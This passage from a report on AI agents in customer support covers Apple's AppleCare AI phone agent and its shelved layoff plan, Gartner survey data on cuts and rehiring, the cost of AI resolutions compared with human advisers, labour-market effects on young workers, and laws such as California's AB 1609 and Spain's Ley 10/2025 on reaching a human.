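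The AI agent answers questions and guides callers through fixes step by step. It transfers them to an adviser if it can't answer or they ask for a person. According to Apple's *Support Assistant Terms of Use* (2026), the adviser then receives a transcript and a list of the steps the customer has already tried. That should spare the customer from starting again and may shorten the adviser's part of the call.

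Apple also keeps the transcript and the call recording, which it may use to train staff, measure satisfaction and improve its call-centre technology. It could probably use them to work out how often customers call again about the same fault, which would be the most useful figure for planning staffing.

In the same terms of use, Apple warns that the AI agent may give wrong or misleading answers. It tells customers to check the answers and says they use the service at their "sole risk" as far as the law allows. Air Canada similarly argued that its customer could have checked its website, and the tribunal rejected the argument. Apple's warning is more explicit, but few people read terms of use before they call support.

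It is unclear who built the system. An anonymous tipster told MacRumors that Apple's partner was Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, but MacRumors could not confirm it. Apple's terms mention partners without naming them.

### The app and the advisers' own tool

Apple began testing a text version, called Support Assistant, in its Apple Support app in August 2025. MacRumors reported in *Apple Continues Improving Apple Support App's AI Assistant* that by February 2026 the software could also help run diagnostics on a device's health and performance. By then Apple had stopped calling it an "Early Preview", and customers could still pass a problem to staff. In August 2026, only a limited number of users had it.

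Apple has also tested an AI tool for AppleCare advisers. MacRumors' *Apple Working on ChatGPT-Style AI Assistant for Customer Support* (2025) describes the tool, "Ask", which drafts answers to customers' technical questions from Apple's internal documents. Advisers can ask it follow-up questions. (The customers' tab in the app later got the same name.) Giving staff this kind of tool raised output by 15% in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. If Ask worked as well at Apple, the company could handle the same number of contacts with fewer advisers even if its AI agents finished no more calls. The published accounts of the 5,000-job plan mention only the phone and web agents.

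### What customers report

The customer who called on 11 May had an iPhone and an iMac that were not syncing contacts. In a forum post titled *AppleCare has gone full AI?*, the customer describes expecting a few questions before speaking to an adviser. Instead, the AI agent asked detailed questions about the fault, directed the customer to particular settings on both devices and had them check their iCloud account on the web. It waited while they did so, and the contacts then synced. The agent never offered to transfer the call. It seems that Apple's agent transfers callers who ask for a person but does not tell every caller that they can ask.

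Others had worse experiences with the app. When one MacRumors reader wanted help with a bug, the assistant replied that customers had to report bugs through Apple's Product Feedback page. Another reader found its answers vague and inconsistent.

These reports don't show how often the software succeeds. People who comment on an Apple news site are not typical customers, and many of the angriest comments under the MacRumors articles are about other companies. One reader had spent days with Adobe's and Adidas's bots, and another got past a mobile operator's bot by saying they wanted to cancel their contract. But the comments suggest that some customers call Apple expecting the AI agent to fail. They may ask for a person at once, and then the agent saves no staff time, even if it could have solved their problem.

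### Which AppleCare work could move

AppleCare handles troubleshooting, repairs, account questions and service plans. Troubleshooting with known steps is the easiest of these to move to AI agents. According to a reply to the May forum post, first-tier call-centre staff have traditionally followed a rigid script, and only the higher tiers may depart from it. An AI agent can follow the same script, and it costs far less than an adviser to keep on the line for half an hour while a customer updates a phone. The τ-bench results on guiding a customer through a phone repair suggest that current models can do most of this work, at least by text.

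Questions about orders and warranties should be easy too, because the answer is usually a date or a status in Apple's records. But Apple's terms limit the Support Assistant to technical support. If Apple applies that limit strictly, advisers still handle many simple questions that software could answer.

Locked accounts are much harder. The customer has to prove who they are after the usual proof has failed, and unlocking an account for an impostor exposes someone's photos, messages and payment details. An adviser also needs permission to change the records. In *AI AppleCare*, the Mac developer Tsai (2026) argues that some faults come from a wrong entry in a server database, which someone senior enough could correct. He thinks these corrections seem to happen only after the problem has become a major news story.

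Scripts and help pages are not enough for a fault with no known fix. The useful response is to collect evidence and pass it to an engineer, but the reader with the bug was sent away to fill in a form. Customers also worked on such faults together on Apple's Support Community forums, which had existed in some form for nearly 30 years. In November 2026 Apple stopped accepting new posts there and announced that it would close the forums on the 20th. Some of those customers will presumably contact Apple instead.

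An AI agent could diagnose a broken screen and perhaps book an appointment, but a technician has to replace the screen. The plan concerned phone and web support, so it presumably did not include technicians' jobs.

Tsai likes chatbots for basic questions because they can be very fast. His main complaint is that difficult cases already reach a point where nobody can help. Replacing first-tier staff would therefore do little harm to customers whose problems those staff can't solve anyway. It would help those customers only if Apple spent some of the savings on senior advisers with the authority to change records and follow up on bugs. A plan to lay off 5,000 people and give some of their work to software doesn't obviously include that spending.

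In 2023, Apple stopped having staff reply to customers on Twitter and YouTube and offered hundreds of those affected a chance to move to phone support, according to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Stop Providing Customer Support on Twitter and YouTube* (2023). Moving to phone support is a less useful option now that an AI agent answers the phone.

### Possible reasons for the pause

Nobody has published a reason for shelving the plan. Tech Times UK's *Apple Considered Replacing 5,000 Support Staff With AI* (2026) raises reliability, customer experience and cost as possible factors but does not establish whether any of them played a part. The change of chief executive, the risk to Apple's reputation and the timing are also plausible explanations.

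**Reliability.** Apple may have found that the AI agents solved fewer problems than it had assumed. The complaints about vague answers and the app's slow release fit this explanation, but Apple kept the AI agent on its main phone line, which it probably would not have done if the agent often failed badly. The agent could still be good enough to answer calls first, with an adviser able to take over, but not good enough to replace 5,000 people. Apple's warning about wrong answers is poor evidence either way, because the company had published a similar one by August 2025 (MacRumors, *Apple Support App to Offer New ChatGPT-Like Feature*, 2025), long before it drew up the plan.

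Some customers value Apple's support because they expect to reach a person. One MacRumors reader called this Apple's huge advantage, and the most popular comment under the August article came from someone who can't stand bots or phone menus. Apple still lets customers reach a person, and it would need enough advisers to keep doing so. But there are no public figures on satisfaction or waiting times, so there is no evidence that the service had deteriorated or that Apple feared it would.

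Apple had good reason to save money. Constantin reports that memory chips were becoming more expensive and that services revenue had fallen from one quarter to the next for the first time since 2022. Apple had also reduced some of its planned budget increases for 2027 and cut marketing. These pressures make the pause harder to explain, unless the plan would have saved less than Apple first thought. Severance pay, the price of the AI service and the work left for other advisers would all reduce the saving. Apple also raised the price of its AppleCare+ plans in July, and customers who pay more may object to having fewer human advisers. No published figures show how Apple weighed these factors.

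John Ternus replaced Tim Cook as chief executive on 1 September, after the plan was drafted but before news broke that it was on hold. Tsai says it isn't clear whether Ternus was reversing one of Cook's ideas. Ternus seems unlikely to have opposed the plan on principle. He has argued for years that Apple should hire fewer people, and he has explored using AI for work that employees do, according to Tech Times UK. Free Press Journal treats the AppleCare plan as part of his overhaul. He was also the known successor by April, so he could have influenced the plan before he took office. The best argument that he stopped it is that he had other priorities. *John Ternus wants to reshape Apple, here's how* (Miller, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's description of a leaner organisation "with a greater focus on engineering". The cuts he has made remove managers between engineers and senior executives, whereas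 laying off support staff would not bring products out any faster.

Apple may have paused the plan to protect its reputation. Dismissing 5,000 people in favour of software would have been very different from its recent cuts. In August the company closed most of a team working on games for its Vision Pro headset and cut staff who worked on Siri, and described the effect as "a limited number of existing roles". Apple's managers could also see what had happened at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank. But public anger about the plan can't have caused the pause, because Bloomberg revealed both in the same report. Apple would have had to anticipate the reaction, and no source says that it did.

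Losing 5,000 advisers in the autumn would have been awkward for Apple, which released new iPhones in September and its first foldable phone, the iPhone Duo, in October. New owners have questions, and a new kind of phone is likely to have faults that no script covers. But if Apple had only wanted to get through the launch season, it would have postponed the cuts to the new year, and Bloomberg's sources described an indefinite hold.

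The known facts don't strongly favour any one of these explanations, and several may be true. Cost is the least convincing explanation, since most of the evidence about Apple's finances favours going ahead with the plan.

The pause also applies only to layoffs. Apple can still shrink AppleCare by not replacing advisers who leave, and MacRumors had raised the possibility of fewer job listings a month before Bloomberg's report. Constantin reports that Apple is holding its headcount flat, but it could do that and still replace departing support staff with engineers. Apple would not have to announce this change, and it would not show up in the total headcount.

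## How many companies cut or rehired, and whether the savings arrived

If Apple shrinks AppleCare by not replacing advisers who leave, it will be doing what many other companies already do. In July and August 2026, Gartner surveyed 275 customer service and support managers. Only 21% said their organisation had cut staff because of AI, and those organisations had cut an average of 16.7% of their workforce over the previous 18 months (Gibson, 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). Meanwhile, 45% reported a hiring freeze, 39% were moving advisers to other parts of the business, and only 20% were using forced reductions.

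If the companies were all the same size and the others had kept their staff numbers steady, these cuts would have removed about 3.5% of the combined workforce in a year and a half. The share of companies making cuts had also barely changed from the 20% that Gartner (2025) found in a survey of 321 managers the previous October, and the one-point difference is well within the margin of error. AI agents improved a great deal between the two surveys, so their ability is evidently not the only thing that decides when companies cut.

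### One in three, perhaps

Seven per cent of the managers said their organisations had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. Only 21% of the companies had cut anyone because of AI, so if every company that rehired was among them, a third of those that cut staff have already taken people back. That is about 19 of 58 companies, a sample small enough that the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half.

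That assumption is doubtful, because the question about rehiring apparently covered any earlier reduction, including cuts made for ordinary reasons such as a bad year. The plans to rehire also cast doubt on it. If the 7% that had rehired and the 11% that planned to are different companies, and all of them had cut because of AI, then only 3 of every 21 companies that made such cuts had no plans to rehire. That is hard to believe when nearly half of all the companies surveyed were not hiring. Some of the rehiring probably followed cuts unrelated to AI, which would make the true share lower than one in three.

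A company that fully reversed its cuts, as Commonwealth Bank did, might answer that it had not reduced staff, and so be left out of the 21%. If every company that rehired did this, the share that rehired would be seven in 28, or a quarter. The survey also counts companies rather than people, so a company that dismissed 200 advisers and took back five counts as having rehired.

### Gartner's forecasts

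Gartner has published three forecasts about companies changing their minds. They sound alike but count different things.

| Announced | Who the forecast covers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Organisations that expected to cut customer-service staff significantly | Half will abandon these plans by 2027 |
| February 2026 | Companies that attributed staff cuts to AI | Half will rehire people for similar work, under other job titles, by 2027 |
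| September 2026 | Employees in any kind of job whom AI replaced | 30% will need to be rehired by 2029, often at a higher cost |

When Gartner (2025) first made the forecast, it cited a poll of 163 managers, 95% of whom planned to keep human staff. The poll is weak support for the forecast, because a company can keep some staff and still cut most of them. That September, Gartner (2025) repeated the forecast and said it expected companies to have fewer human advisers, but still some.

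Gartner's own surveys allow a rough check of the forecast. In October 2025, 31% of managers had made layoffs because of AI or planned to by March 2027 (Gartner, 2026). By the following summer, 20% were using forced reductions. If the two groups of companies are comparable, about a third of those layoffs had not happened. This fits the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because some companies may have dropped their plans while others may still be waiting.

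The second forecast is harder to check. Gartner (2026) expects companies to rehire under different job titles, and an outsider can't easily tell a rehired adviser from a new "customer success specialist". Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, said that broader economic conditions had influenced most recent cuts. If so, some companies will rehire because business improves, and their rehiring will be weak evidence about the software. Ross treats the 7% and 11% in the 2026 survey as early support for the forecast, but they are consistent with it only if most of the companies that rehired had cut because of AI.

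The third forecast, which Gartner (2026) made for the whole economy, can be compared with data from the workforce-data company Visier, which found that employers rehire 5.3% of the people they dismiss, according to HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire*. That figure covers dismissals for every reason, and some people will return later. Still, for Gartner to be right, employers would have to rehire workers replaced by AI at nearly six times that rate.

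Gartner sells advice to the managers it surveys, and it uses its press releases to advertise its reports, webinars and customer-service conference. It recommends redesigning support jobs gradually, which takes more planning, and so probably more advice, than dismissing staff or making no change. This doesn't make its survey results wrong, but its forecasts are much less reliable because it does not publish a method that would let others reproduce the "half" figure.

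### Returns and budgets

*AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of the managers in the 2026 survey, representing about 11 companies, said their organisations had achieved the return they expected from AI. Even if all of those companies had cut staff, about four in five of the companies that cut would have fallen short of what they expected. The other 96% did not necessarily lose money. Some had presumably gained less than they hoped, and others had only just begun.

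A separate Gartner survey of 199 managers in April and May 2026 found that AI spending had risen by 38% and total support budgets by only 2%, according to *AI spend by customer service surges* (Gibson, 2026). If a support department with a $10 million budget spends a tenth of it on AI, those increases take its AI spending from $1 million to $1.38 million and its total budget to $10.2 million. That leaves $8.82 million for everything else, which is 2% less than before and also has to cover any pay rises, so the department has to save on staff whether or not the AI has taken over any of their work.

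Emily Potosky, another Gartner analyst, thinks companies usually cut staff to pay for AI, not because AI is ready to take over (Gartner, 2026). This would explain why some companies cut first and rehire later. It would also make "because of AI" a poor guide to what the software can do, since a manager who cut jobs to fund a pilot could truthfully give that reason.

### What an AI resolution costs

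*Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the cost of a human-handled call as $2 to $10 and the expected cost of an AI agent as "pennies". Published prices are higher. Fin charges $0.99 per resolution, and Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 costs $4.80 an hour, or 64 cents for an eight-minute call. A company that pays by the hour also pays for failed calls, so if the software solves half of all calls, each solved call costs $1.28.

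In the earlier example, a support centre receives 100,000 contacts a month and an AI agent closes the easier half. At Fin's price of $0.99 per closed contact, the company pays $49,500 a month. To show whether that is cheap, the table divides the fee by the number of full-time equivalents the company saves in each case, and repeats the calculation at $3.

| Case | Full-time equivalents saved | Monthly fee per full-time equivalent at $0.99 | At $3 |
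|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent closes the easier half | 35 | $1,430 | $4,320 |
| A fifth of those return to staff | 24 | $2,100 | $6,350 |
| The harder half also take a minute longer | 17 | $2,970 | $9,000 |

An American adviser who works 160 hours a month at $20 an hour costs $3,200 before benefits. The company therefore saves money in all three cases, although in the last one it saves only about $230 per full-time equivalent. Counting benefits and office space would increase the saving.

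The result is different if the advisers work in the Philippines, where call-centre pay ranges from about $243 to $1,948 a month, according to Rogelberg in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. In two of the three cases, Fin's fee for replacing an adviser is higher than even the best-paid adviser's wage. Contractors charge clients more than the wage to cover supervisors, offices and profit, so the AI agent may still be cheaper than the better-paid advisers, but it probably isn't cheaper than the rest. A company that has already moved its simple contacts offshore has much less to gain from automating them than one that answers them in Ohio.

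The example may overstate the cost of both staff and Fin. Chat advisers often handle several customers at once, so each contact can cost less than eight minutes of an adviser's pay. Fin's fee would fall by a fifth if all 10,000 returning customers went back to the same conversation, because the charge is then cancelled.

The fee also leaves out much of the cost. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* adds the software that connects the AI agent to the company's systems, the controls on what it may do and the system that retrieves documents for it. Someone also has to keep those documents accurate, as Salesforce learned from its duplicate pages on resetting passwords. Gartner reports that the organisations it considers most advanced invest nearly 1.8 times more in data and knowledge than in AI uses. Much of that cost is one-off, so a large support centre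 can spread it over more contacts than a small one.

### Whether prices will rise

The table's last column uses $3 because Gartner (2026) predicted in January that by 2030 a resolution by generative AI would cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore advisers cost. Its main reasons were that data centres are becoming more expensive, AI companies will stop selling below cost to win customers, and companies will use AI for more complicated requests that take more computing and more skilled people to set up.

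At $3 per resolution, the AI agent in the example would cost more than the American adviser in every case, which is a reason to doubt that companies would pay that much for easy contacts. If an adviser who costs $3,200 a month spends 120 hours on contacts, a five-minute contact costs $2.22 and an 11-minute one costs $4.89. An AI company that charged $3 for five-minute contacts would lose those customers to human staff or a cheaper rival, but $3 would still be well below the adviser's cost for 11-minute contacts. Gartner's forecast is therefore most plausible for harder work, where a higher price per resolution would not mean that AI had become a worse deal.

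Customer Service Manager's *Gartner's AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong*, by an executive at a contact-centre supplier, blames the way the industry sells AI, with vendors charging by consumption and clients consuming more than they expect. The writer has an interest in the argument, but the pricing method does affect who bears the cost of a long conversation. The vendor bears it if the price is per resolution, and the client does if the price is per minute or per unit of computing. Pricing per resolution also makes it much easier for a company to compare an AI agent with its staff, provided that it checks how many "resolved" cases come back.

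### Call-centre jobs around the world

Revelio Labs estimates how many people work in call centres worldwide, which surveys of managers can't show. Its estimate is now 5.3% below the peak in December 2023. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show a fall from a year earlier, and the latest fall is the steepest.

The decline in call-centre employment began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but the timing alone doesn't show that chatbots caused it. Revelio Labs' comparison with other office work is better evidence. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move with other office and administrative employment, but after ChatGPT launched, it stalled or shrank while the rest kept growing. A general slump would have affected both. However, better apps and websites could also have reduced calls.

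Only 10.8% of the middle-income workers who changed jobs moved up to technical support, customer success, software or data work, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

The Philippines seems to be an exception. Its contact-centre association reported that the workforce grew from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, and expects about 1.73 million in 2026, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026). Industry leaders partly credited AI for the growth.

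Both sets of figures can be right, because when an American company closes a domestic call centre and hires a contractor in Manila, the American total falls and the Philippine one rises. AI may even encourage such moves. Rogelberg cites economists who argue that it expands offshore work, and in the study of the software company's chat staff, the AI assistant made advisers outside the United States more fluent in English. The two sources also count different things, since the association's total includes business process management, which covers office work as well as calls. The association represents the companies that do this work.

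Job growth in Philippine outsourcing is slowing too. IBPAP, the association for the wider outsourcing industry, had planned for 2.5 million workers by 2028, but in August 2026 it lowered that to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, according to Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox*. The low end of that range is below the 1.9 million who worked in the industry in 2025. Employment grew by 8.2% in 2023 and 4.4% in 2025, and figures in IBPAP's *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* imply growth of about 2.6% in 2026. Revenue is growing faster than employment, partly because clients increasingly pay for results instead of hours. The main challenge is creating enough entry-level jobs, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

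The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks 18 occupations that it considers exposed to AI, which together account for about 10 million jobs. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025 while total employment rose by 0.8%, and customer service representatives had the largest losses, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). The bureau expects customer service employment to decline over the decade to 2034.

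### Young advisers

Hiring freezes affect people who don't work at the company yet, many of them young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up.

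The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Most of this gap came from reduced hiring, and there was no comparable gap among older workers.

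Customer service representatives follow the same pattern. Their employment has fallen noticeably in the two youngest groups, aged 22 to 30, and grown in every older group, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures every month.

Part of this could happen without anyone losing a job. The youngest group spans only four years, so about a quarter of its members turn 26 each year. If a company stopped hiring and nobody resigned, everyone in the group would move into the older groups within four years. Workers in less exposed jobs also age out of the group, but employers there hire enough young people to replace them.

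Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some differences between jobs more and less exposed to AI predate ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP sample, which contains many large firms, than in national surveys. Two findings support the AI explanation. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than work alongside it.

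Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the finding against public data. They compared the change in young workers' employment in exposed industries with the change in other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. By this measure, young workers' relative employment fell about 16% in official records of hiring and employment. In a national household survey, it fell about 12%, but only about 2% when the researchers gave small groups of workers the same weight as large ones, and that 2% decline could easily be chance.

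Meng and Chen then repeated the calculation for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years after them. The relative losses were between 15% and 18%, although language models played no part. Young people in these industries seem to do badly whenever employers become cautious. In the earlier periods, however, exposed industries also shed older workers, whereas their employment of older workers has recently held up. Meng and Chen conclude that AI may have contributed but that they cannot show this with their data.

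Other researchers using the household survey disagree even about the direction of the effect. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less among workers in exposed occupations, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found that the rate at which young people enter highly exposed jobs had fallen by roughly 14%, according to CMSWire's *Anthropic finds customer service reps among jobs most vulnerable to AI*. These findings can both be true, because a new graduate who can't get a call-centre job and takes one in a shop is never counted as an unemployed call-centre worker.

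The payroll data are the most useful of these sources for customer service because they identify each worker's occupation and age. They suggest that American companies are hiring fewer young advisers. It is still unclear how much of that is due to AI agents and how much to offshoring or caution.

### Losses that layoff counts miss

The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Between January 2026 and the early autumn, employers cited AI for 116,175 cuts in all kinds of work, according to HRD's *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*. The count includes ordinary cuts that employers blame on AI, but it leaves out jobs lost through attrition.

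Attrition can shrink a team as much as a layoff. A company that loses about 12% of its staff each year could make Gartner's average cut of 16.7% over 18 months without dismissing anyone, as long as it didn't replace those who left. At Klarna's attrition rate of about 20% a year, a hiring freeze would do it in ten months. Turnover in support jobs is often higher than that, so a freeze can shrink a team before customers or journalists notice.

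In Gartner's October 2025 survey, 63% of managers said they were gradually reducing frontline staff through attrition, although only 20% said they had reduced staff because of AI and 55% reported stable staffing. These answers are consistent only if the 63% includes companies that had barely started or that did not attribute the reduction to AI. Similarly, in the 2026 survey, more than twice as many companies had frozen hiring as had cut staff because of AI. The 21% therefore probably understates how many support teams are shrinking, though not necessarily how many are shrinking because of AI.

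Outsourcing also hides job losses, because the jobs disappear at the contractor and not at the company whose customers it serves. In the Philippines, even the contractor may not announce a layoff, because employers can put workers on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without formally ending their employment. Nearshore Americas reports allegations that the American contractor TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers. Dozens of former employees complained to the labour department that they had lost their jobs because Verizon, the telecommunications company, had ended its contract with TTEC. Nearshore Americas doesn't say why Verizon ended the contract, so AI may have played no part. Philippine unions want a law, the Magna Carta for BPO Workers, that would restrict the use of floating status when a foreign client cancels or shrinks a contract.

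## California's law on reaching a human, and similar rules

Unlike the law Philippine unions want, a new California law would protect support workers only indirectly, and perhaps only some of them. It limits how far large companies can rely on software alone to serve customers. From 1 January 2027, these companies must make a good-faith effort to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes if they ask for one, or else book them an appointment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026, promising "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots", according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026).

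### What the California law requires

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses that provide goods and services to California residents and have more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally. It excludes services that offer a free version with a paid upgrade, and its wording doesn't make clear whether customers who have bought the upgrade are protected.

The company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every channel where it provides customer service, including chat and phone. It complies if its software recognises commonly understood commands, menu choices or spoken requests. A June version also required this feature to be "clear and conspicuous", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), but lawmakers dropped those words. Apple's phone agent would probably comply, though it apparently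 doesn't tell every caller that they can ask for a person.

The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and no company has to open a channel it did not offer on 1 January 2027. Pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour. The duty applies during the hours when the company customarily maintains "customer-service functions", which include ten hours a day over a five-day week or eight hours a day over a full week. It is unclear whether a company extends those hours by letting an AI agent answer all night.

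A covered company may not present a chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial, so a bot like Cursor's "Sam" would need that disclosure.

The law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, consumer reporting agencies, lines reserved for employees or other businesses, and phone and water services that comply with state utility rules. It also excuses companies that miss the deadline because of emergencies, power cuts, computer outages or other unforeseen events beyond their control.

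Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but it is unclear from the text whether every late call is a separate violation. If it is, 1,000 late calls could cost a company almost $10 million. A company meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, which should protect one that staffs its lines sensibly but has a short run of late calls.

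### One customer's request

Suppose a customer in Fresno buys a fridge from a national retailer and the fridge stops cooling. At 4 pm on Friday they open the retailer's chat, where an AI agent keeps sending them a delivery-tracking link. At 4:06 they type "I want to talk to a person".

The 15 minutes start with that request. If the AI agent asks for further details first, as some companies set Fin to do, the time spent on those questions counts toward the 15 minutes. By 4:21 the company must have made a good-faith effort to connect the customer to an adviser or offered a specific appointment within one business day. The company can choose either, so a customer with food spoiling in the fridge may have to wait until Monday afternoon. An April version would have let the customer choose between text, email and phone for the conversation with the adviser, according to the California Assembly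 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not.

After an adviser answers, the customer may have to wait again while the adviser checks the warranty or transfers them to the repair team. The company must try to keep each of these later waits to 15 minutes, and all waits together, including queues for a more senior person, to an hour. The first adviser can be any employee, contractor or representative who provides customer service or technical support, even if they can't solve the problem.

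If nobody answers or offers an appointment, the customer cannot sue under this law and can only complain to a prosecutor. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that an earlier version required companies to run a complaints process for customers who could not reach a person, and let the attorney general write detailed rules. Lawmakers removed both provisions. The law also does not require anyone to repair the fridge, although the customer keeps any rights under other laws, such as the right Air Canada's customer used to make a claim over a false answer.

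### The case for and against

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur wrote the bill after waiting hours on the phone to fill a basic prescription and finally going to the pharmacy instead, according to GovTech. Its sponsor was the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include call-centre staff. A coalition of unions argued that chatbots get stuck in loops and that customers lose hours of work over simple questions, such as the status of a medicine. The unions also have an interest in protecting customer-service jobs.

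In January 2026, Assemblymember Zbur's office (2026) first proposed a much stricter version, which required access to a live person within five minutes of a request. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the time limits too rigid, and lawmakers later extended them and added the appointment option. The Assembly approved the final version 58 to 18.

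The Senate committee's analysis cites a survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, about one in eight of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. The survey is good evidence that people want an alternative to the bot, but it suggests that many callers would hang up before a 15-minute deadline.

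CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, argued that companies would have to staff for peak demand at all times unless call-backs counted as compliance. It also warned that time limits would push advisers to hurry and make it harder to prioritize fraud or safety cases. The final law includes several changes the groups asked for. It accepts appointments, lists power cuts and outages as valid excuses, and uses the account address to decide who is a Californian. The groups also asked for 48 hours for deferred contact and no penalties calculated per call, but the law grants neither.

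Internet Works, an industry group, argued that companies would drop useful chatbots and offer static help pages instead. This objection is weaker against the final text, because the 15-minute duty also covers phone lines without AI. A company that dropped its bot but kept its phone line would still have to meet the deadline. One that offered only help pages and email might avoid it, but would presumably annoy many customers.

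### Spain's stricter law

Spain passed its law, *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), in December 2025. *Los servicios de atención al cliente de las entidades financieras* (Palá Laguna, 2026) described it as already in force in January 2026. Companies have 12 months from its entry into force to adapt, so their deadline falls around the end of 2026, at about the same time as California's law takes effect.

It covers many more companies. Providers of water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecoms and financial services must comply whatever their size, although rules specific to telecoms and finance take precedence. Any other company that sells mainly to consumers must comply if it has at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million.

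A company may not use automated answering as its only form of service. Customers must be able to ask for a person at any point in a conversation with a bot, and the company must ensure that 95% of these requests "on average" reach one in under three minutes. Because this wording mixes two standards, a regulator could require that 95% of customers reach a person in under three minutes, or only that the average wait be under three minutes, which would let some customers wait much longer.

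A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor during the same call. If the transfer would take three minutes or more, the company may call the customer back the same working day. Companies may not cut off callers because of a long wait. They must give priority on the phone to people aged 65 or over and people with disabilities. Providers of continuous basic services, such as electricity, must take reports of interruptions around the clock.

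Companies must also pay for a yearly audit of their service measurements and publish the results. They may not send a satisfaction survey until they have resolved the customer's problem, which should make the scores more informative than ratings a bot requests after its first answer. In a dispute, the company must prove that it complied.

### Proposals in Washington and Brussels

US Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* in July 2025. The bill would require a business using AI for customer service to tell customers so at the start of each contact and, on request, transfer them immediately to a person in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, would enforce these rules and could exempt some kinds of business. Employers would also have to give 120 days' notice before moving at least 30%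 of a call centre's work abroad. They would go on a public list and lose access to new federal grants and guaranteed loans for up to five years.

Senator Gallego's office says the bill would protect both jobs and customer service. Industry analysts warn that it could create more problems than it solves, according to Mitchell's *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (2025). The bill is still in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

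The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, concerns manipulative design, influencer marketing, addictive products and personalised prices. The Commission's outline does not mention access to a human adviser. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would ban any online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. That might cover a chatbot that falsely claimed no staff were available, but it would not require a company to have any. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

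| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who must comply | Time limit for reaching a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | Businesses with over $500 million in national revenue | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Spain, Ley 10/2025 | Law, with the adaptation period about to end | Basic services of any size and larger consumer companies | Three minutes for 95% of requests |
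| US, Keep Call Centers in America Act | Bill in a Senate committee | For-profit businesses generally | Immediate transfer to a person in the US |
| EU, Digital Fairness Act | Commission proposal | Businesses dealing with EU consumers | None in the Commission's outline |

### What a deadline does to staffing

When a company has a deadline for connecting customers to a person, the number of staff it needs depends on how many customers ask for one in the busiest hour. Suppose 120 customers an hour ask for a person on a Monday morning, and each takes ten minutes of an adviser's time. That keeps 20 advisers constantly busy, whether the AI agent resolves another 100 contacts that hour or 1,000. With 20 or fewer advisers, the queue tends to grow for as long as the rush lasts.

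The standard queueing formula gives the share of customers who wait longer than a time *t*:

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = C\,e^{-(N-R)\,t/s}$$

*N* is the number of advisers, *R* is the load (20 in this case), *s* is the average time per customer, and *C* is the chance that a customer has to wait, which falls as *N* rises. The formula assumes that customers arrive at random and nobody hangs up.

| Advisers on duty | Customers who wait over 3 minutes | Customers who wait over 15 minutes |
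|---|---|---|
| 21 | 56% | 17% |
| 22 | 31% | 3% |
| 23 | 17% | under 1% |
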